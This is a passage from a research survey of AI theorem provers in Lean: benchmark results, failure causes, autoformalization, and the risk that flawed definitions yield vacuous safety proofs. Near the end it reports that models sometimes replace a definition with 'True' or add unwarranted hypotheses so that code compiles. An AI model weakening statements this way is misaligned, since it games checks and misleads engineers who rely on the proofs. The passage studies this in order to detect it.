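M2F gained almost nothing in the last four hours, while Aristotle solved nine more files. 70% of Aristotle's solutions came after the first half hour, so short time limits can greatly understate what an agent can do. On MathAdv, Codex scored 14.1% with ten minutes per problem. OpenGauss scored 8.1% with five minutes per problem, and could only read and edit files. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what the same model could prove overnight.

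In FormalProofBench, stronger models tended to run code early and search Mathlib only to fill specific gaps, while weaker ones often kept searching for lemmas that do not exist. But running code correlated only modestly with success. GPT-5 scored 17% with very few runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4% with many. Longer reasoning did not always help. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8% without its thinking mode and 3% with it.

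Claude Opus 4.5 took about 67 minutes and cost $1.34 per problem, or about $4 per problem solved. Proving safety lemmas would be cheap compared with expert labour even at a hundred times that cost.

### Why proofs failed

Long and colleagues sorted the failures on CAM-Bench into three overlapping groups:

| Cause of failure | General models, 32 attempts | M2F, 57 failures | Aristotle, 75 failures |
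|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misused library results | 72.6% | 31 (54.4%) | 38 (50.7%) |
| Errors with types, dimensions or side conditions | 50.8% | 26 (45.6%) | 29 (38.7%) |
| Poor decomposition or loss of control over a long proof | 71.5% | 39 (68.4%) | 52 (69.3%) |

The first group includes both invented lemma names and real gaps in Mathlib, for example in convexity, duality and positive semidefinite matrices. Quadratic certificates rely on positive semidefinite matrices, so better coverage of them in Mathlib would directly help safety proofs.

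Long proofs remain the main difficulty for the two agents. M2F failed on only 57 of 200 files, and the 39 failures in the last row are about a fifth of the sample. Codex proved 45 problems in MathAdv, but only seven of its proofs chained together three or more intermediate results. The tank claim took seven lemmas and a final argument, so a person or a planning system would probably have to divide it up before such an agent could prove it.

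Yang and colleagues classified 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1 on AMBER. In 47.3% of them, the model had used a theorem or definition that does not exist, and in 32.7% it had misapplied a real one. Another 15.2% came from unfinished proofs and 4.8% from formatting. Searching Mathlib should prevent many of the errors involving nonexistent theorems and definitions. Problems with library results would probably remain common, because they still occurred in about half of the agents' failures on CAM-Bench.

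### Unfamiliar definitions and reworded statements

The quantum problems in *Ax-Prover* resemble proofs about a particular vehicle or power grid, because Mathlib lacks the physics terms and every file defines its own observables or density matrices. One problem is to prove that the diagonal entries of an observable are real. The prover has to unpack the local definition to learn that an observable is a Hermitian matrix, which equals its own conjugate transpose. Each diagonal entry therefore equals its own complex conjugate, so it is real. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed because it misread the type of a field in the local definition.

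On the harder of the two quantum sets, Ax-Prover solved 92%, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 48% and Kimina-Prover 34%. (The overall scores are less reliable because the printed figures for the four systems imply different numbers of easy problems.) *Ax-Prover* attributes the gap to the specialized provers' narrow training. The gap may also reflect that those provers had one attempt without feedback, while Ax-Prover could call its model, Claude Sonnet 4, up to 200 times and check each step. Sonnet 4 solved only 18% in a single attempt without tools, so repeated calls and checking alone can account for a gap of this size.

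The 96% score on quantum theory also comes from fairly short proofs, of at most about 50 lines. The team built the set partly by generating proofs automatically, which may favour problems that a model can solve. Scores on abstract algebra are lower, at 64% for Ax-Prover and 24% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Changes to Mathlib can also cause problems for specialized provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released at the end of April 2025, still used a square-root lemma that Mathlib had deprecated in early March. A prover that searches the current library can find the replacement.

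AMBER tests whether models can supply a missing definition and then prove that it is correct. For example, to minimize ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, where A is a symmetric positive-definite matrix, a model must first define the solution, A⁻¹b, and then prove that the function has its minimum there. If the model only had to prove that a minimum exists, it could cite a general theorem without finding A⁻¹b. An engineer looking for a certificate must likewise write down B and then prove that it satisfies the required conditions.

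In another type of AMBER problem, the prover converts an optimization problem into a standard form and proves that every permitted solution of one version has a counterpart in the other with the same value. This is similar to proving that a simplified model covers everything a detailed model can do. The general template would accept an exact copy of the original problem, so a useful task must specify the form of the result.

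Yang and colleagues report that general models consistently beat specialized provers on AMBER: the general models solved 12, 12 and 9 of the 200 problems, and the specialized provers solved 8 each. They suggest that training on proofs makes models worse at following instructions with several parts, but differences this small are weak support for that explanation.

Rewording a theorem can also change whether a model proves it. MathAdv has 30 problems, 16 of them in probability, that experts rewrote to look different while requiring the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only the original version of six problems and only the rewritten version of none. The counts were four and zero for DeepSeek-R1, and two and one for GPT-5.4.

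Some rewritten versions may be harder to prove in Lean. In one original problem, the prover has to show that all weighted averages of three points form a given triangle. The rewritten version uses the smallest convex set containing the points, so the prover also has to connect that definition with weighted averages. Engineers also have to choose how to formulate a safety specification, and a version close to Mathlib's existing lemmas will often be easier to prove.

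### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the five benchmarks lists differential equations as a subject. A few may appear under other headings, since MathAdv took some of its Fourier problems from a textbook on boundary value problems, but there is no score for them. The table compares the benchmarks with the six kinds of proof obligation:

| Obligation | Nearest problems | No separate score for |
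|---|---|---|
| The model is well defined | Measure theory and probability exercises | Existence of solutions to differential equations; Markov kernels of particular systems |
| Soundness theorem | Random walks; convergence of algorithms | Barrier and Lyapunov theorems; results that use Itô's formula |
| Certificate conditions | Convexity and matrix inequalities | Bounds on a certificate's expected value after one step |
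| Numerical bounds | Numerical analysis | Rigorous bounds on exponentials and sines; enclosures of trajectories |
| A simpler model over-approximates a detailed one | Converting optimization problems | Relations between models that change over time |
| Bounds on a neural network | None | All of them |

The convergence problems call for arguments similar to those in safety proofs. An optimization algorithm such as gradient descent is a discrete-time system whose state is the current guess. Proofs that it makes progress usually show that the function being minimized never increases from one step to the next, and a Lyapunov function must satisfy the same condition.

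Mathlib's coverage limits what a benchmark can include. Ravi and colleagues accepted only problems that could be stated and proved with the Mathlib of the time. Yuan and colleagues set aside 23 problems because Mathlib lacked the necessary theory. One is a theorem about curved spaces. Its usual proof depends on the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which bounds how fast the volume of a ball grows with its radius. Mathlib lacks both the inequality and several definitions needed to state the theorem.

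This selection makes provers look better prepared for safety proofs than they are. For example, FormalProofBench would have had to reject a lemma about the drone in gusty wind because Mathlib lacks the version of Itô's formula that the lemma needs. A prover's score on the accepted problems doesn't measure whether it could first build that missing theory.

The scores on all five benchmarks are probably lower than newer models would get. The models scored here all date from May 2026 or earlier, before GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind LLM2Cert, and GPT-6.1, which Han used. The scores on probability problems are so low that it is hard to guess how much newer models would improve on them.

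Researchers could build a benchmark for the missing obligations before Mathlib adds the necessary definitions, because a problem file can include its own, as the quantum problems do. The definition of safety for a differential equation given earlier takes only four lines. MathFin and the BrownianMotion package could supply much of the theory for random systems in continuous time. It would be harder to find people who know both control theory and Lean well enough to check that each statement means what an engineer would want.

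## How well competition scores predict success elsewhere

To test fairly whether scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench predict success on other mathematics, researchers would need to run the same models on the benchmarks and on other problems, with the same number of attempts and the same proving loop.

Differences in difficulty can complicate comparisons between scores on competition problems and textbook exercises. In *Compile to Compress*, Li and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Kimina prover 64 attempts per problem on several benchmarks. It proved 77.5% of the problems in miniF2F, 14.6% of the undergraduate exercises in ProofNet, and 10 problems, or about 1.5%, in PutnamBench. The ProofNet score falls between the scores on the two competition benchmarks, so a prover that does worse on a textbook than on miniF2F may do so only because the textbook's problems are harder.

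### Current competition scores

The best systems have almost nothing left to solve in miniF2F, and PutnamBench is close behind.

| System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph | – | 99.4% |
| Goedel-Architect, guided by informal proofs | 100% | 88.8% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | – | 87.9% |
| Goedel-Architect | 99.2% | 75.6% |
| Hilbert | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| AxProverBase | – | 54.7% |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 50.4% |
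| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 97.1% | 41.5% |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 93.0% | 13.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 92.6% | 13.0% |

Most of these figures come from a comparison in *Goedel-Architect*. Leang and colleagues report the figures for Pythagoras-Prover. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure for Aleph, which is a claim by Aleph's developer, Logical Intelligence.

The miniF2F test has 244 problems, so the difference between 99.2% and 99.6% is one problem. PutnamBench still distinguishes small open provers from large systems, but it will soon be unable to distinguish the large systems from each other.

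These scores also depend heavily on the loop around the model. Goedel-Architect writes a plan of lemmas, tries to prove them, and revises the plan when some fail. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 200 PutnamBench problems with its first plans and 508 after 16 rounds of revision. The same model reached 99.2% on miniF2F in this loop. *LAMP* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a related model, solved only 56% of a 32-problem sample of miniF2F in a different loop. A competition score therefore measures a model, a loop and a budget together, and an engineer who changes any of them can't count on the same result.

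Familiar wording may also inflate the scores. Leang and colleagues had a language model alter the miniF2F problems, for example by generalizing, simplifying or reformulating them, and every prover they tested lost accuracy. Familiarity may not be the only reason, because a generalized problem can be harder than the original.

### Rankings on other benchmarks

Several teams have tested specialized provers on other mathematics:

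- Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TaoBench*, used analysis exercises stated with unfamiliar definitions.
- Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, used theorems about optimization, in a benchmark called OptBench.
- Letson and colleagues used unfinished proofs from Lean projects.
- Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025), in *RLMEval*, used the main theorems of six Lean projects.
- *LAMP* used combinatorics on words, a field missing from Mathlib.

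Three provers appear in enough of these tests to compare. The table gives the number of attempts per problem in brackets.

| Prover | miniF2F | TaoBench | OptBench | SorryDB | Combinatorics on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 92.6% (1,024) | 49.3% (128) | – | 11.3% (32) | 1.1% (1) |
| Kimina-Prover, 7B or 8B | 77.5% (64) | 22.0% (128) | 5.8% (32) | 7.7% (32) | 3.3% (1) |
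| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 75.6% (32) | 41.3% (128) | 14.3% (32) | – | 8.9% (1) |

Goedel-Prover leads on miniF2F, TaoBench and SorryDB but comes last on combinatorics on words. The combinatorics result is doubtful because, in LAMP's check of its setup on ten miniF2F problems, the 32B Goedel-Prover solved only two while the smaller 8B version solved six. Something in the setup probably lowered the larger model's score.

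Provers with similar scores on miniF2F can differ greatly on other benchmarks, as DeepSeek and Kimina show. Kimina scored two points higher than DeepSeek on miniF2F, with twice as many attempts. But DeepSeek solved about two to three times as many problems as Kimina on TaoBench, OptBench and combinatorics on words. On RLMEval, DeepSeek scored 10.3% and an early version of Kimina scored 4.2%.

With only three provers, a rank correlation would mean little, because two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in six. The miniF2F column also mixes budgets, and its top score probably belongs to the 32B model, though *Goedel-Architect* doesn't give the size. None of the systems that score above 95% on miniF2F appears in the other columns, so the table gives no evidence about how well the strongest competition systems do elsewhere.

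*LAMP* comes closest to a fair test. It ran three general models in the same loop with the same budget, on 90 theorems about words and on 32 miniF2F problems:

| Model | miniF2F sample | Combinatorics on words |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 31 of 32 | 87 of 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 of 32 | 62 of 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 of 32 | 80 of 90 |

Kimi came first on both, but Claude and DeepSeek changed places, so someone choosing between those two by their competition scores would have picked the worse model for the new field. The competition sample is small, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Claude may also have made better use of the loop's reference tool for combinatorics on words, which was of little use on miniF2F.

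### The same exercises with two sets of definitions

Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* builds many basic concepts from scratch instead of taking them from Mathlib. Taylor and colleagues took 150 exercises from it and put each into a file with the definitions needed to state it. GPT-5.1 then restated every exercise with Mathlib's definitions. Reviewers who knew both analysis and Lean judged 108 of the pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly so, and corrected the other 11. Each pair therefore expresses almost the same mathematics using different definitions.

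| Model | Attempts | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no written reasoning | 128 | 54.7% | 38.0% | 16.7 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 22.7 |
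| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% | 14.7 |

When the problems use Tao's definitions instead of Mathlib's, the five specialized settings lose about 26 points on average and the three general models lose about 17. GPT-5.1 with eight attempts did better on Tao's definitions than every specialized prover with 128 attempts, although three of the specialized settings did better than GPT-5.1 on Mathlib's.

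The loss grows with the number of definitions in the file. On the 35 exercises that need no definitions, the models solved an average of 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of Mathlib's. On the 34 that need ten or more, they solved 6% of Tao's versions and 53% of Mathlib's.

One exercise shows why. Suppose P(m + 1) implies P(m) for every natural number m, and P(n) holds. The task is to prove P(m) for all m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Tao's version defines the natural numbers as a new type, defines addition by recursion, and defines m ≤ n to mean n = m + a for some a. A proof by induction on n needs the fact that m ≤ n + 1 implies m ≤ n or m = n + 1. Mathlib already has this fact for its own natural numbers, but the prover has to prove it for Tao's.

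The file contains only what is needed to state the exercise and omits most of the lemmas that Tao's readers would have proved by that point. The provers therefore face both unfamiliar definitions and missing lemmas, and TaoBench does not separate the effects of the two on the scores.

Taylor and colleagues also removed the definitions from the prompts. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then solved 46 exercises, down from 74, and Kimina-Prover solved 30, down from 33. Every model tested this way did better with the definitions, although Taylor and colleagues conclude that local definitions can harm a prover. A more cautious conclusion is that Kimina-Prover made very little use of the definitions.

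### What this means for world models

A world model of a power grid has to define the grid's lines, generators and controllers, which could easily take more than ten definitions. In that case, the 6% success rate would be a serious cause for concern.

The results by chapter are more encouraging, because most of the loss came from set theory. That chapter has 64 of the 150 exercises but accounts for 161 of the 194 solutions that the specialized settings lost between the two versions. On the other 86 exercises, the specialized settings lost about 8 points on average. On continuous functions, the models did slightly better with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's.

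This may depend on whether the new definitions replace Mathlib's basic objects or build on them. Tao's version of the squeeze theorem, from the chapter on continuous functions, uses five definitions, including those of a limit and of a point close to a set. But the inputs and outputs of its functions are Mathlib's real numbers, so every Mathlib lemma about inequalities still applies. Most world models would be built the same way. The tank's temperature is an ordinary real number and its disturbance has an ordinary Gaussian distribution, so only the terms defined using them are new.

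Exercises about series are an exception. No model solved any of the six when they were stated with Tao's definitions, but the models solved 44% of the Mathlib versions on average. Taylor and colleagues don't report how the number of definitions varies by chapter, so it is unclear whether provers have more trouble with many definitions or with definitions that replace basic concepts.

An engineer can reduce the problem by proving bridging lemmas early. If a grid model defines its own notion of stability, for example, one lemma could show that this notion is equivalent to a definition already in a Lean library. The prover could then use that library's theorems. Similarly, if a model defines a new type for the state of a valve and a tank, a few lemmas showing that the type behaves like a pair of ordinary values would let the prover use existing theorems about measurability.

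GPT-5.1's lead on Tao's definitions comes entirely from set theory, where it solved 41 exercises and the best specialized prover solved 25. On the other 86 exercises, GPT-5.1 solved 37 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, with sixteen times as many attempts, solved 49. General models thus seem to have the greatest advantage when the definitions are most unfamiliar.

### Unfinished proofs from real projects

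Letson and colleagues collected 5,663 gaps marked with `sorry` in 78 active Lean projects, and tested provers on 1,000 recent ones. A prover has to fill one gap inside an existing file. Nobody had published solutions to these gaps at the time, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

| Prover | 32 independent attempts | Up to 16 rounds with error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.5% | 27.9% |
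| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.2% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 11.3% | – |
| Qwen 3 | 8.1% | – |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 7.7% | – |

With a search tool for Mathlib, Gemini 3 Flash filled 30.3% of the gaps, up from 27.9% without it. Lean's standard tactics, which involve no language model, filled 8.4%, more than Kimina-Prover did in 32 attempts. They also filled some gaps that no language model could. An engineer should try the tactics first, since they take almost no compute.

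Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover did relatively better on gaps from benchmark repositories, which include competition problems, than on those from other projects. Letson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the provers trained on competition mathematics, learned an older version of Lean, and learned to write whole proofs rather than fill gaps.

Two of the gaps come from the mathematics that stochastic safety proofs use. One task in the BrownianMotion package is to prove that if a process has paths that are continuous from the right and have limits from the left, then its squared norm does too. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded when it had error messages but no search tool. It read the definition and proved the two parts separately, using the squared norm of the original left limit as the new left limit. With the search tool, it relied on a lemma that doesn't exist. Goedel-Prover outlined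 a proof but left `sorry` in every step.

The other gap, from a project on the central limit theorem, requires a proof that a function on a product of probability spaces is integrable. The models without tools failed, but Lean's tactics and the version of Gemini with search both succeeded, using lemmas from Mathlib. A proof about the tank needs lemmas of both kinds, so a prover for safety work must be able to determine when to search the library and when to work directly from a definition.

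All the provers together filled 35.7% of the gaps. This probably understates their ability, because some of the statements may be false and no prover could add helper lemmas or imports. The models also date from January 2026 or earlier.

Poiroux and colleagues chose harder material for RLMEval, which contains 613 theorems that the developers of six projects treated as main steps. The human proofs average 16.6 lines. Averaged across the six projects, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 8.8% of the theorems with 128 attempts at each, and 10.3% when it also had an informal proof. Out of all 613 theorems, it proved about 9% with the informal proofs. On miniF2F, it proved 75.6% with only 32 attempts at each.

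Helper lemmas made more difference than informal proofs. When the model could use minor lemmas already proved in the project, its score without informal proofs rose from 8.8% to 14.7%. On a project about information theory and probability, the score rose from 10.5% to 21.8%. On a project about Carleson's theorem, a hard result in Fourier analysis, the model's best score in any setting was only 3.6%.

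Competition training did not always help on RLMEval. Llemma, a language model trained on mathematics but not specifically for proof search, proved 31 of the theorems when given informal proofs. Early versions of Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover, which were trained for proof search, proved 24 and 20. All these models are now old and wrote whole proofs without seeing error messages, so their low scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

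### Retraining an olympiad prover for optimization

Li, Nie and colleagues tested whether further training can make up for a prover's narrow earlier training. They started with BFS-Prover-V2-7B, a step-by-step prover that learned mainly from olympiad-style problems. Their benchmark, OptBench, has 400 theorems from a Lean library on optimization. The theorems cover basic calculus in many dimensions, convexity, and the analysis of algorithms.

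Li, Nie and colleagues used language models to translate textbooks on convex and real analysis into Lean, then trained the prover on the resulting proofs. Its score on OptBench fell, even when they kept only the proofs that looked most familiar to the model. They attribute this to the prover copying the textbooks' style and starting to generate steps that Lean accepts but that don't help complete the proof.

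They give an example with positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ, where the goal is to prove

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0.

A prover may split off Σ vᵢ because it is clearly positive. It must then show that the sum of the remaining terms is non-negative, which is false when every uᵢ and vᵢ is 1. Lean accepts the split because it is a correct rewriting, so the search wastes its budget on a goal that cannot be proved.

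Two changes to the training worked better. First, the prover searched for its own proofs of statements from Mathlib, the textbooks and about 7,000 translated problems, and trained on the ones it found, so it learned new mathematics in a style that already suited it. Second, it was trained to prefer steps that had led to a finished proof over alternatives that had failed or used up the search budget.

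| OptBench theorems | Before, 32 attempts | After, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic calculus (121) | 36.4% | 55.4% |
| Convexity (135) | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Analysis of algorithms (144) | 16.7% | 48.6% |
| All (400) | 32.0% | 55.3% |

With a single attempt, the overall score rose from 13.3% to 37.8%. Most of the improvement came from the prover's own proofs, which alone brought the 32-attempt score to 50.0%.

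After the retraining, the model's score on the olympiad problems in miniF2F was unchanged with 32 attempts per problem and slightly higher with one. On ProofNet, the number of problems solved with 32 attempts each rose from 42 to 49. Anyone comparing the two versions by their miniF2F scores would have thought them nearly identical, although the retrained version was far better at optimization.

Some of the gain may come from overlap, because the convex analysis textbook covers the kind of theorems OptBench tests. The gains also shrank with each round of training, and the final prover still failed on 45% of the theorems.

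### Unfamiliar material or a missing skill

One explanation for these low scores is that provers were trained on too little of the relevant mathematics. If so, retraining, a search tool or an agentic loop should fix the problem. The other explanation is that provers lack the skill of reasoning from unfamiliar definitions, which competition problems rarely require.

OptProver supports the first explanation. TaoBench also supports it, finding that Tao's exercises are no harder than Mathlib's when they need no new definitions. Error messages also raised scores on SorryDB and may have contributed to the large gain from the agentic loop on CAM-Bench.

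Lack of exposure to a field can't fully explain the weak results of small specialized provers, though. In the tests on combinatorics on words, every system received the same definitions and lemmas, and none is likely to have been trained on much Lean code about the field. Yet Kimi K2.6, a general model, proved 58.9% of the theorems in a single attempt without tools or feedback, far more than any specialized prover. It was much better at using what was in the prompt. Running Kimi in a loop with planning and error messages raised its score to 84.4%, and adding search tools raised it to 96.7%.

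For safety proofs, retraining a prover can only help with mathematics that many problems share. Someone could retrain a prover on martingales, using the many theorems in textbooks, and apply it to many systems. But there may be only a few dozen statements about a particular power grid, far fewer than the thousands that OptProver used. To prove these, the prover has to work from definitions in its prompt. General models currently do this better, which somewhat supports ARIA's decision to rely on them.

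It is less clear whether general models still lack part of this skill. They lost an average of 17 points on TaoBench, which suggests that they do, but they wrote those proofs without error messages or a search tool. The failure on Tao's natural numbers may come from having to prove many small facts without a mistake, which is much easier when the compiler reports each error.

Running a current general model in an agentic loop on both versions of TaoBench would help settle this. If the gap almost disappeared, engineers could write world models with whatever definitions suited them. If it remained, they would have good reason to stay close to Mathlib's definitions and prove bridging lemmas by hand. Trying all 300 statements would cost about $130 at Goedel-Architect's average of $0.44 per PutnamBench problem.

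## Formalizing the missing theory and checking its definitions

The largest gaps in Lean for safety proofs are textbook theorems, such as global existence for differential equations and Itô's formula for several Brownian motions. Filling these gaps requires writing definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, but no new mathematics. Language models can now do most of that writing.

### Turning textbooks into Lean

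Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *M2F* that their agent converted 479 pages of mathematics into Lean in about three weeks. These were 312 pages of a real analysis textbook, 140 pages of Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* and 27 pages from research papers. The resulting Lean code has 153,853 lines, about as many as MathFin. Volunteers on the BrownianMotion package also took three weeks to prove everything in Degenne's 40-page plan, though their subject was more advanced than a first course in analysis.

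M2F works in two stages:

1. The agent splits the text into blocks, such as a definition or a theorem. A language model writes a Lean version of each block, with `sorry` in place of any proof. If the file does not compile, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.
2. The agent freezes the statements, and the model replaces each `sorry` with a proof, using the book's own proof as a guide. The agent keeps an edit only if it reduces the number of compiler errors, or leaves that number unchanged and reduces the number of gaps.

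More than half of the blocks compiled without any repair, and the agent eventually filled all 875 gaps.

Neither stage tests what a statement means, so a theorem that compiles because the model left out half of its conclusion counts as a success. Wang and colleagues therefore had an expert compare each of the 875 theorem statements with its source passage, checking the quantifiers, hypotheses and conclusion. All of them passed. The team did not use language models for this check, because a model reviewing a statement may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

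The library has 4,116 declarations, so most of it consists of definitions and helper lemmas. If a definition is wrong, a theorem can match the book word for word and still mean something else, so an auditor has to check the definitions that each statement depends on. Anyone can inspect the Lean code, but comparing M2F with other systems is harder. *LeanFlow* (2026), which presents a similar system, explains that a direct comparison would require running M2F on LeanFlow's own documents with the same model, Mathlib version, prompts, budget and acceptance criteria, and that this is difficult with the material now public.

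At M2F's average of about 23 pages a day, formalizing a ten-page treatment of global existence would take about half a day. That rate may not hold for stochastic calculus, since denser books need more code. M2F wrote about 110 lines of Lean per page of real analysis and 755 per page of convex analysis. Even so, the volume of machine-written Lean is growing quickly. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) cites a project called ATLAS, which reports more than 45,000 declarations from 26 textbooks.

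### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that makes about 156 Lean proofs. A smaller release in August had ten results, each with a Lean certificate, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

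The manuscripts cover number theory, algebraic geometry, mathematical physics and computational complexity, among other fields (Chip, *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki*, 2026). Free Press Journal also lists operator algebras, statistical physics and equations related to fluids, so at least some of the manuscripts concern differential equations. None of these reports breaks down the Lean proofs by field, so it is unclear whether any of those proofs adds to the theory that safety proofs need.

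Outsiders had checked little of this by the time of the reports. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Those three presumably had no Lean version, since the Lean kernel would have rejected a proof with that error.

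If even a modest share of OpenAI's results hold up, a model this strong could surely prove global existence for differential equations. Han's theorem on the stochastic heat equation, which GPT-6.1 helped to prove, also suggests this. But formalization lagged behind the mathematics even at OpenAI. More than half of its main results had no Lean version on release. The company says it will add more Lean versions as they become available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

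### Getting a result into Mathlib

To add a theorem to Mathlib, a contributor submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read and comment on. Automated tests compile it with the rest of the library and enforce style rules. Reviewers then check whether Mathlib already has the result, whether the statement is general enough for other users, and whether its definitions fit the existing ones. A maintainer must approve the final version.

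Moving results into Mathlib takes time even when the proofs are finished. Doll and Shames keep a separate folder in their control-theory library for results intended for Mathlib, including missing lemmas about topology and differential equations. They also had to write their own definition of functions integrable over every bounded time interval, which they want to move to Mathlib as well.

Machine-written code lengthens the review queue. If Mathlib's 28 maintainers equally divided the code that the M2F agent wrote in three weeks, each would have about 5,500 lines to review. Much of that code would be unsuitable for Mathlib anyway, because the library already contains most of a first course in real analysis, usually in a more general form.

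Developers who publish a separate package avoid the queue. They can release a theorem as soon as it compiles and limit the proof to the case they need. MathFin's most general version of Itô's formula, for example, assumes a single Brownian motion and a fixed starting point. Mathlib's reviewers would probably want a version for a much wider class of processes.

The drawback of this speed is that packages are harder to combine. Each MathFin release works with one version each of Lean, Mathlib and BrownianMotion. An engineer who also wants Doll and Shames's stability theorems has to find compatible versions or update one of the packages. The two libraries may also define the same concept differently, and someone then has to prove that the definitions are equivalent.

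### A definition that makes every system stable

The Lean kernel checks that a proof follows from the definitions, but it cannot check the definitions themselves, because a definition is not a claim that could be false. The following definition of Lyapunov stability looks right at first. `Φ t x` is the state at time t of a system that started at x.

```lean
def Stable (Φ : ℝ → ℝ → ℝ) (x₀ : ℝ) : Prop :=
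  ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ δ : ℝ, ∀ t ≥ (0 : ℝ), ∀ x,
    |x - x₀| < δ → |Φ t x - x₀| < ε

theorem reactor_stable (Φ : ℝ → ℝ → ℝ) (x₀ : ℝ) : Stable Φ x₀ := by
  intro ε _
  exact ⟨0, fun t _ x hx ↦ absurd hx (not_lt.mpr (abs_nonneg _))⟩
```

The definition should require δ > 0, but it contains only `∃ δ : ℝ`. The proof sets δ = 0. No state is at a distance less than 0 from x₀, so the condition on trajectories never applies. The theorem therefore holds for every function Φ, including one that describes a reactor whose temperature deviation grows as e^(5t). An engineer who reads only the theorem's name and sees that Lean accepted it would think the reactor is safe.

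Contradictory hypotheses have the same effect, and each can look sensible alone. Suppose a theorem about the water tank assumes that the disturbance w has mean 0 and variance 0.01 and that |w| never exceeds 0.1. These assumptions are compatible, since w could be 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. If someone then raises the variance to 0.02 to match new measurements but leaves the limit unchanged, no such disturbance exists, because a quantity that never exceeds 0.1 in size has a variance of at most 0.01. From these assumptions, Lean would accept both a proof that the tank never overheats and a proof that it always does.

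Automated provers make such mistakes more dangerous because they will use the shortest proof they find, whereas a person who proved `reactor_stable` in two lines would probably be suspicious.

Most of a safety proof does not need this scrutiny. If the final theorem is stated correctly, a badly stated lemma in its proof cannot make it false, because the Lean kernel checks every step. Reviewers only have to check the final theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. In the continuous-time temperature example, these definitions include Brownian motion, the Itô integral and what counts as a solution, but not the barrier certificate, the generator or supermartingales, which appear only in the proof. A prover can therefore safely use thousands of unreviewed lemmas from a library like M2F's, provided that experts have checked the few definitions used in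 the final theorem's statement.

### How often machine-written statements are wrong

TaoBench, which restates Tao's analysis exercises with Mathlib's definitions, gives some idea of the error rate. When Taylor and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for translations with no other help, about 60% compiled, and a much smaller share also had the right meaning. Web search raised the share that compiled to about 90%. In the final procedure, the model also had to judge whether each translation was equivalent to the original, and it tried again when a translation failed. There were 79 compiler errors and 154 failures of the equivalence check, so meaning was harder to get right than syntax.

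Human experts still found mistakes in translations that had passed both checks. The paper's main text reports 33 issues among the 150 translations and says the experts supplied corrected versions, but its appendix says 11 statements needed correction. The paper does not explain the difference, so the error rate was between 7% and 22%.

CAM-Bench's figure is close to the lower end. Before release, a language model compared each candidate Lean declaration with its source exercise and judged 7.5% of them unusable, even though these had already passed the compiler and an earlier review by a model. Long and colleagues excluded them unless they were corrected and passed a new review. The true rate could be higher, because a model reviewer can miss errors.

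None of the 875 statements in M2F's audit failed, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. An error rate of 7% would have produced about 61 failures. M2F's statements may be better, perhaps because the textbook's wording was close to what Lean needs, or its audit may have been more lenient.

Even 7% would be too high for safety work. Suppose the final claim about a power grid depends on ten new definitions, and a model has an independent 7% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance of at least one wrong definition is then about 52%. The dangerous errors are those that make the claim easier to prove, because a failed proof would probably reveal the ones that make it harder.

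Models sometimes make such errors while trying to get code to compile. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a model replaces the definition of a Cauchy sequence with `True`, so every sequence counts as Cauchy and the exercise becomes trivial. Another common problem is "hypothesis creep", in which a theorem gradually acquires assumptions that its source does not have. Each added assumption makes the theorem easier to prove and less useful. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* mentions this problem in connection with a project by Ilin.

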